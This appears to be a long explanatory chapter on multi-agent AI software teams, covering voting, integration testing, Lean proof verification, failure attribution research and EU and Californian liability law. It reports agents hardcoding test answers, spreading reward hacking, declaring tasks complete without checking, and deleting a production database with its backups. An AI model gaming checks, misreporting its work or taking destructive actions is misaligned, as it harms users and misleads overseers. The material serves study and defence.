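| 4 | 98.9% | More than 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with a required lead of three votes. It completed the puzzle without a single error.

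The method depends on very small steps. If an agent made 1,000 moves at a time and got each move right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would have every move right. Nearly all the wrong answers would differ from each other, so the system would need an enormous number of attempts before any answer came up more often than the others.

The answers also have to be short and definite so that a program can count identical ones. Two workers will almost never write identical storage code for the contact list, even if both versions are correct. A program could instead test both versions by running them on the same inputs and comparing the results. In the puzzle, the researchers also supplied a strategy that works and could calculate the right move for any step. This let them measure *p* on a sample and choose *k* before they paid for the full run.

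If the 20 parts in the earlier example met these conditions, requiring a two-vote lead would raise the chance of success from 36% to 95%, again assuming independent errors. But Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when they accepted long or badly formatted answers. They therefore discarded such answers as signs of confusion, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

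Voting lowers accuracy where a model is usually wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. Repeated votes may also add nothing. When Mahmud had three models review each chip module five times, 93–94% of the modules received five identical verdicts, and majority voting did not improve accuracy.

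### Correct parts that make a wrong whole

Suppose the contact list's storage code rewrites the whole file each time it saves a contact. Each save takes a tenth of a second, and the code's contract allows half a second. The import code saves contacts one at a time and passes a test with five contacts. Both parts are correct, but a user who imports 10,000 contacts has to wait almost 17 minutes.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often features that work alone fail together. Their 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so the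 hidden tests add no new requirements.

All the agents passed nearly every visible test, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The worst gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. Size alone predicts the gap poorly, since some large programs divide into simple parts. The experiment did not divide the features among workers, but a team that did would probably have more trouble, because each worker would see less of how the features combine.

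### Promises that depend on other promises

A team often has to verify a part before the others exist. It can do so by checking a conditional promise, namely that the part works if the parts it relies on keep their own promises. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In the contact list, these promises protect the zero at the start of a phone number:

- Import always passes on phone numbers as text.
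- Storage returns phone numbers as text if it receives them as text.
- Printing shows the first zero if storage returns text.

Import's promise is unconditional. If import keeps it, storage receives text and must return text, so printing must show the zero. This holds for every imported contact, and the team can check each promise separately.

The reasoning can fail when promises depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the duplicate-merging code reads records from storage and writes the merged ones back. Its promise is to write text if it reads text, and storage's promise is to return text if the merging code writes text. The program then loads an old file in which Kim's number is the numeral 7700900123, without its first zero. Storage returns a numeral, the merging code writes a numeral back, and neither promise is broken, because nothing ensures that either promise's condition is ever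 met.

The team can repair the argument by checking that every phone number is text when the program loads the file. If so, and if neither part ever turns text into a numeral, the first wrong value cannot appear at any step.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a check for circular reasoning because the Prove2Me platform compiled each proof separately and assumed that the statements it relied on were true. If the proof of theorem A used theorem B and the proof of B used A, both could pass even if both theorems were false. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one of the agents therefore told the project's readers it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

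Anthropic recompiled every proof outside the platform the next morning. The agents' plan for this recheck included confirming that the dependency graph had no loops. A day later, the team built the entire proof as a single Lean project.

### Testing after the last merge

A program with 20 parts has more than a million possible combinations of parts, so nobody can test them all. The dependency graph and the user's request show which ones matter most. Integration tests, which run on the combined program, should cover:

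- **Every connection in the graph, with the real code on both sides.** A search that works with a stub may fail with the actual storage.
- **Features that users will combine.** A user may import a spreadsheet, merge the duplicates and then search for Kim.
- **The data that the first promises rely on.** The tests should load an old file as well as one that the new program wrote.
- **Errors and their messages.** The program should respond sensibly to a damaged spreadsheet.
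- **Time and memory at a realistic size.** A test with 10,000 contacts would expose the slow import.

In one run that Li and colleagues examined, Kimi Code translated a program based on bidict, a Python library. Four workers wrote separate modules, and the orchestrator merged them. The orchestrator then checked the program's normal output and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, but ignored the separate channel for error messages. It had already noticed that the translation's error messages were simpler than the original's and that the translation handled arguments differently, but it declared the task complete anyway. Li and colleagues counted 18 cases in which an orchestrator declared success without fully checking the combined result.

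Assigning a check to a worker does not ensure that the worker completes it. Claude Code asked one worker to look for inputs that would break the argument handling in a translated program. A rate limit interrupted the worker, and nobody took over its search. The program failed one of 148 official tests, though the search might not have found that fault.

The final tests have to follow the last merge, and they should be run again after even a small repair, because any later change produces a program that nobody has tested. In seven cases, agents merged work after the verification. Carlini's compiler team had a related problem near the end of its project, when new features often broke old ones. Carlini added an automatic pipeline that tested every change and stopped those that broke existing code.

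### What a proof checker guarantees

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. An accepted proof covers every case, including those that tests would miss, but it proves only the statement as written. If someone carelessly stated Fermat's Last Theorem with *n* required to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no such number would exist, so Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

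To make the Fermat statement easier to check, Anthropic used comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization. It confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file, which relies only on Lean's standard mathematical library. People still have to check that the reference statement expresses the theorem, but they do not have to read the proof.

Comparator also ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. A second checker, nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, accepted every part of the proof too. A fault in one kernel could let a false proof through, but the two are much less likely to share the same fault.

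A flaw elsewhere in Lean shows why the axioms a proof uses also matter. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny false proof that Lean marked as correct. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a part at an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same part was both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from such a contradiction.

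The kernel was sound. The false proof used `native_decide`, a command that lets Lean rely on the result of compiled code. This adds an axiom, which appears when a user lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Anthropic's build of the Fermat proof fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, so it would have rejected such a proof. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

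### Passing the check without doing the task

Workers can also satisfy a check without doing the work. One agent in SpecBench had to write a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table that stored the inputs of the visible tests and could not compile anything else.

This behaviour can spread through a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents that rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared work record, particularly if it was marked as accepted. Many copied it even when it was marked as rejected. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

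Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating. An orchestrator should probably also remove rejected cheats from the records that other workers read, and correct the faulty test at once. All the problems in these experiments had a faulty test, so the results do not show how often agents would cheat when an honest solution can pass.

The usual defence is to keep some tests hidden from the workers, because a table of memorised answers fails as soon as the inputs change. In SpecBench, hidden tests revealed large gaps. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents shorter programming problems that were easy to cheat on, and found that hidden tests added little, while a language model judging the solutions was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating. Hidden tests may have been more useful in SpecBench because they combine features, which gives them more ways to expose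 a program that passes the visible tests without really working.

A failed hidden test does not prove that a worker cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point, and it applies to SpecBench too, where Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. An honest worker may have misunderstood how two features interact. The orchestrator should reject the part either way, and should also re-examine everything else the worker submitted if the worker cheated.

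Hidden tests lose their value if the orchestrator sends every failed input back to the worker, because the worker can then write code for just those inputs. The orchestrator can instead name the requirement that the part failed to meet, generate new inputs for the next attempt, and save one set of tests until after the last merge.

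## How can an error be traced to the agent that made it?

When the combined program fails a test, the team still has to find the mistake. Failure attribution means working out, from the record of a failed run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. The agent whose output looks wrong is often not the one that made the mistake, because it may have worked correctly from another agent's faulty output.

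### A worker that followed a faulty brief

In the contact-list program, the contract specifies that `last_call` holds the length of the last call in seconds. The user asks for a report of everybody whose last call lasted more than ten minutes. The team's log is short:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 | Writes the storage, which saves the length of each call in seconds |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Tells worker 2 that `last_call` is in minutes |
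| 3 | Worker 2 | Writes a report with the condition `last_call > 10` |
| 4 | Worker 2 | Tests the report with the values 5 and 12; it lists only the second |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Merges the parts and runs the report, which lists a 45-second call to Kim |

The wrong number is in worker 2's code, but the orchestrator made the mistake at step 2. Worker 2 followed its brief exactly, and its test passed because the test used the same unit as the brief. If the brief had given the right unit, worker 2 would presumably have written `last_call > 600`, and Kim would not have been in the report.

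*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real log in which the mistake was in the middle of the chain. An agent called WebSurfer fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. Another, called Assistant, used it at step 16 to compare two rankings, and at step 19 the team answered that five films were on both. The right answer was six. The table placed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but Assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The web search had found everything the team needed, and the final answer only repeated Assistant's mistake.

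### What makes an error decisive

A run can contain many mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a way to single out the one that matters. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take one agent's mistake at step *t*, keep everything before it, replace it with a correct action and adjust the later actions accordingly. Call the resulting run *τ*′. The mistake is a decisive error if:

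*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest one. In the contact-list log, either a correct unit at step 2 or the number 600 at step 3 would have made the report correct, so they would attribute the failure to step 2.

The answer can change if the team has a checker. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of failed runs called TraceElephant and looks for the point at which each failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it, the paper holds the second agent responsible because the run could still have succeeded until then. Suppose a reviewer had to compare every brief with the contract and had approved the brief for worker 2. Zhang's rule would still identify the orchestrator, while Chen's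 would identify the reviewer. A developer would want to know about both agents' errors.

These definitions assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Two agents working in parallel can make mistakes at the same moment, and then neither mistake is the earliest. A dependency graph helps only if one agent used the other's result.

### The Who&When study

Zhang and colleagues compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions that can require web searches and work with files. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a separate team for each of 126 questions, and the logs of these teams have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

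Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one responsible agent, the step where the decisive error occurred and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. Each expert was uncertain about 15–30% of the labels. All three discussed those cases until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then each expert checked another's work. This took 84 hours in total, partly because checking a web search can mean visiting every page that the agent visited.

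The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error in three ways:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains.

They ran each method once with the right answer to the original question and once without it. This table gives the averages of the two runs.

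| | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Exact step, CaptainAgent logs | Exact step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. It worked worst for finding the step, and on the short logs it did worse than a random guess. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty in finding one detail in a long text. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

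The methods were still somewhat useful. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method placed the error within five steps of its actual location 43% of the time, which narrows a search. Using that method to choose the agent, then going step by step through only that agent's actions, raised exact-step accuracy to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One logs, which may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first.

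### Following an error through a graph

Newer methods first reconstruct how each step used the results of earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, do this in five stages:

1. A model lists every step that looks at least slightly wrong, with a reason.
2. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and if the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
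3. It proposes a decisive error, using the graph and the right answer to the task.
4. The system searches along the arrows in both directions from that step. For a step *i*, it takes a version of the run with every step up to *i* corrected and the rest unchanged. A model predicts the outcome, and the system measures its similarity to the right answer, *S*(*i*). The benefit of correcting step *i* is *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1).
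5. The model chooses the decisive error from the proposed step and those whose correction helped.

In one Magentic-One log, the team had to find the missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, Assistant made up a solution based on those definitions, which led to the answer "k" instead of a backtick. DCFA identified step 12 as the decisive error and rated corrections to step 8 or 9 as helpful but not enough to fully repair the run. The choice of step 12 relies on a wider definition of a decisive error than Zhang's. If no single correction would save a run, Wang and colleagues count as decisive the error whose correction would reduce the failure most.

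*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a system that finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer, and works backwards to every step that supplied information for it. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. In the contact-list log, EMFA would trace the wrong report at step 5 back to the condition at step 3 and the unit at step 2.

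EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress, because a run with such a loop may contain no false information to trace. Each of the two searches yields at most two suspects. For each suspect, a model judges whether a minimal repair would have made the run succeed. If several repairs would have, fixed rules help to choose between the suspects, for example between the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out.

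Both systems were tested on Who&When, with these results for the exact step:

| | Uses the right answer | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | In half the tests | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, best model for each set | Yes | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

On the CaptainAgent logs, DCFA scored an average of 12.5 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method it was compared with. On the Magentic-One logs, it scored an average of 4.0 points higher. EMFA named the right agent in 66.7% of the CaptainAgent logs and 74.1% of the Magentic-One logs. It led its strongest rival by 4.4 points on the CaptainAgent logs and 3.45 points on the Magentic-One logs. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so the 3.45-point lead amounts to two logs and could easily be due to chance.

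EMFA is easier to use on real failures, because a team investigating one often does not know the right answer. DCFA is also slow, taking about 300 seconds per log. Without its search along the arrows, it takes 32 seconds and loses less than 3 points of accuracy. Neither system reruns anything, so each "counterfactual" is a model's judgement of what would have happened.

Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, also follows errors through a graph. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 logs and the right agent in 72.3%. The same model found only 17.9% of the steps when it simply read the whole log, so an organised search seems to help much more than a newer model alone.

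### How much the scores mean

An accuracy of 50% means that a method agrees with the experts' labels half the time, but experts often disagree with each other. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 logs, and the experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted their starting with code. Chen and colleagues add that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from the logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not everything they had read.

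A later collection, Who&When Pro, avoids this uncertainty by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's developers inserted a mistake into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 logs with a known cause. On 300 of these logs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But planted errors can be recognisable without the rest of the log. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step without seeing any other, and it found the planted error in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems.

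Rerunning the task gives stronger evidence than a label. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) did this with single agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. Five times, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. They also repeated the agent's own action five times from the same point, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help.

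The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over these repeats, but 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. The method shows that an action would have made the run succeed, which is what a developer most needs to know, but the repair may come later than the original mistake. It also requires restoring the environment exactly, which is much harder if agents have sent emails or used live websites.

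### When two errors are each enough

Suppose a run succeeds only if the program passes every test. Worker 1's storage keeps only one of two people called Kim, and worker 2's spreadsheet import drops the zero at the start of phone numbers. Each mistake causes a different test to fail, so the run would still fail if only one were corrected. Neither mistake is therefore decisive, even though both workers made one.

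Zhang's definition avoids this result only if "adjusting the later actions" includes repairing the second worker's unrelated mistake. In that case, the first mistake is decisive only because it came first. DCFA's wider definition does not settle the matter either, because correcting either mistake makes one of the two failed tests pass.

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that handles such cases. An action that contributed to an outcome has a degree of responsibility of:

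1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action alone. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote was critical, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the contact-list example, the outcome depends on either worker only once the other's mistake has been corrected, so *k* is 1 and each worker's degree is 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

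These degrees can add up to more than 1. In the log with the faulty brief, correcting either the brief or the code would have made the report right, so both have a degree of 1. The measure therefore does not distinguish an agent that introduced a wrong unit from one that had good reason to rely on it.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) identifies another weakness in the measure, which ignores how many combinations an agent belongs to. Suppose a team could have saved a run by correcting agents 1 and 3 together, or agents 2 and 3 together. All three agents have a degree of one half, although agent 3 is part of every solution. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference made by correcting an agent over every order in which the team could correct them all. This gives agent 3 two thirds and the other two one sixth each.

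Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

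What somebody should have known may matter more for blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who does not know about a drug's well-documented side effects. Similarly, worker 2 has little blame if it received only the brief, but more if it was told to read the contract first. This measure still leaves out the agent's intentions and what else it could have done. Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA to judge accountability automatically, and which people answer for any harm is a separate, legal question.

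### When the error is in the plan or the contract

Suppose the contract had given no unit for `last_call`. Worker 1 saves seconds and worker 2 assumes minutes. Neither has broken the contract, and changing either worker's code would make the parts fit. Both choices therefore count as decisive errors, and under the rule of taking the earliest, worker 1 would get the blame because it started first. A similar mismatch occurred in python-fsutil, where one worker returned file permissions as a number and another expected text. The lasting fix is to add the missing clause to the contract.

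A missing part is even harder to trace to an agent. In the verifiers run, the orchestrator didn't assign the core module to any worker, so no worker's log contains the mistake. The closest thing to a decisive step is the one where the orchestrator finished assigning work.

Agents may often fail without taking a wrong action. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs in which single agents served simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed the actions and could confirm, in only 66 runs, a step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human when it could still have finished the task.

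If developers fixed the division of work before the run, the log may contain no step at which anyone chose it. A method that has to name an agent and a step will still name them, even if the division caused the error. The method would be better if it also allowed the answers "the plan or contract" and "no single step".

A person investigating by hand can apply Meyer's rule for contracts, starting at the part that failed and moving back to the part that supplied its input whenever that input was already wrong. If every part kept its contract, the fault must be in the contracts, in the way they fit together, or in what they leave out of the user's request. An orchestrator can also test a suspect brief by giving it to a fresh worker. If that worker makes the same mistake, the brief is probably at fault, although two copies of one model may also share a tendency to make that mistake.

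### What to record from the start

None of this works if the record is incomplete, and nobody can recreate an agent's context after the run if the harness did not save it. For the log with the faulty brief, an investigator would need these records:

| Record | What it establishes | In the contact-list log |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the request, plan and contracts, with author and time | Which agreement applied when a worker acted | The contract specified seconds throughout |
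| Everything each agent had in view at each step | What the agent could have known | Worker 2 saw "minutes" and not the contract |
| Every change, with the agent and its reason | Who introduced a fault, and on what basis | Worker 2 wrote `> 10` because of its brief |
| The source of each piece of information | How an error spread | The wrong unit came from the orchestrator |
| Every check, with the version tested, the inputs and the result | Which faults a check could have caught | Worker 2's test never used the real storage |
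| A copy of the files and environment at each hand-off | Whether a correction would have worked | Somebody can rerun step 3 with a corrected brief |

Chen and colleagues tested how much some of these records help, using TraceElephant's 220 failed runs. With complete records, an agent that searched the log found the exact step in 30% of cases and the responsible agent in 66%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures were 17% and 54%. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure for the step to 33%.

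Ordinary monitoring often omits the information most useful for tracing an error. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs in which one component chose the wrong record and the mistake took effect only several steps later. With full logs, five models found the original mistake in 34–97% of runs. When the logs kept only the general fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, the models still recognised almost every failed run but found the original mistake in at most 0.5% of them. Nearly all their answers pointed to the later step where the damage appeared.

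Removing only the content of the decisions, such as which record a component had selected, reduced every model's accuracy to zero. With a much smaller log that kept the decisions, the identity of each component, the source of its information and the evidence from the final check, the models found the mistake in 86–100% of runs. These runs were artificial and had only one kind of fault, so real logs will probably need to include more.

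Models may also name a culprit when the logs don't contain enough evidence to identify one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs with different causes but identical logs, and told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient if they could not identify the cause. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations before naming a cause lowered the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude Opus 5, but did not change it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max.

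## Which people and organisations answer for harm done by a team of agents?

A loss raises three separate questions: which agent's action caused it, who had the duty and the power to prevent it, and who must pay. The answer to each is often a different party. A perfect log can identify the agent that made the decisive error, but that agent cannot compensate anybody, because it has no money and nobody can sue it.

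### One deletion, five parties

Suppose a firm runs an online address book. An employee asks the firm's orchestrator, a product from another company, to tidy the customers' records. The orchestrator finds and rents a data-cleaning worker agent that a third company offers online. Both agents run on a model from a fourth company.

The contract between the agents requires the worker to "remove duplicate contacts". The orchestrator's plan defines duplicates as records with the same name and phone number, but the contract omits this definition. The worker treats any two records with the same name as duplicates. The orchestrator shows the employee the message "8,200 duplicates found", the employee approves the deletion, and the worker permanently deletes one record from each pair. Customers who know two people called Kim lose one of the numbers, and the firm has no backup.

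The worker's action caused the loss, with help from the vague wording, and neither agent broke the contract. The second question has more answers:

| Party | Its part in the loss | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that guesses when an instruction is unclear | Train it to ask, and warn builders about the weakness |
| Orchestrator's builder | Sold a system that writes vague contracts | Require a definition and a test before any deletion |
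| Worker's builder | Rented out an agent that deletes permanently | Make the agent archive records first |
| Address-book firm | Gave agents access to its only copy of the data | Keep a backup that no agent can reach |
| Employee | Approved the deletion | Ask for examples of the duplicates |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how unevenly knowledge is spread along such a chain. Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users know best what they need the system for, but may know nothing about weaknesses found further back in the chain. In the example, the firm knew that the numbers were irreplaceable and the worker's builder knew that its agent deleted permanently, but neither knew both facts.

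A real case in April 2026 involved a similar chain of companies, though only one agent. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. It misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Backups offer little protection if an agent has permission to delete them.

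### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who could not have known, and blaming the whole organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson argued for asking what each person contributed, knew and could have done differently.

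The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Large teams write software, often on top of other people's code, and everyone involved can also blame the computer. Teams of agents involve even more people, and the address-book firm may not even know that whoever built the worker agent exists.

When it is hard to tell who is responsible for an automated system's failure, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The person who takes the blame can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

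The employee in the example is in this position. The message gave a number but no records, so the employee could not recognise the mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, warns against adding people to a chain of agents "merely to absorb liability". It recommends making approval more demanding when a decision is uncertain or important, and leaving people alone otherwise, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

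An experiment with mock jurors shows how blame can move from an AI to the people and company involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 people in the United States two short cases each, from a set of four that included a loss of data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. After learning that an AI is not a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three.

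At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. In the second round, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to say how common the effect is, and the cases involved a single AI system. But even the lower figure suggests that blaming the AI can reduce victims' compensation, which usually falls as their own share of the fault rises.

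### Compensation under the EU's product rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anybody was careless. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December.

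Suppose one customer of the address book is a retired teacher who lost friends' numbers, and another is a plumber who lost clients' numbers. The firm is the product's manufacturer, so the teacher can claim from it if the product lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The plumber cannot claim, because the directive excludes the loss of data for professional use. Businesses such as PocketOS would likewise have to rely on their contracts or on other national laws.

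The teacher may also have a claim against the companies behind the agents. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Components include software and connected digital services. The firm chose to connect the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's builder could be liable, as could the model developer if the model itself was defective.

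It is less clear whether the hired worker counts as a component. Nobody at the firm chose it, so a court would have to decide whether general permission to hire outside agents amounts to consent. The worker's builder might also have a defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect results from the product manufacturer's instructions. An agent wrote the instruction "Remove duplicate contacts", and the directive does not specify whether an instruction written by a company's agent counts as the company's own.

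Companies that are liable for the same damage are liable "jointly and severally", so the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the teacher's loss is €600, the firm's share of responsibility is 60%, and the firm is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the teacher could collect at most €240. Under joint and several liability, the teacher can collect all €600 from the orchestrator's builder, if that company is liable too. The builder can then try to recover part of that money from the others under national law.

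The ambiguous contract between the two agents matters mainly when the companies divide the compensation afterwards, because a contract cannot limit what a company owes the injured person under the directive.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agents' logs, and presumes a defect if the company does not. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can still try to rebut either presumption. These rules help the teacher, who cannot reconstruct what two agents agreed.

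A separate proposed directive would have covered claims that a company was careless with AI. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national negligence laws still govern such claims.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates what companies must do before and during the use of AI systems, but it does not set compensation for harm. The European Commission considers that the Act's definitions cover agents, although its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes this thinking as preliminary.

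The most detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. Tidying an address book is probably not a high-risk use, but sorting job applications is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

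If the same agents sorted job applications, the duties would fall on three kinds of company:

- **The provider**, which puts the system on the market under its own name, must make sure that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight.
- **Suppliers** of models, tools and components must have a written agreement with the provider about the information, access and help they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.
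- **The deployer**, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then share its documentation and any known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

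The European Commission's *Article 26* also offers some protection against moral crumple zones by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who sees only a count of the affected records would hardly meet that standard. A breach of the Act could also affect who pays, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage.

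### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has removed the excuse that Nissenbaum warned about. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The ban is narrow. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, still lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The worker's builder could not argue that its agent decided on its own to delete the records, but it could blame the orchestrator's vague contract. The orchestrator's builder could in turn blame the worker for not asking what "duplicate" meant, and a court would have to decide between the two companies.

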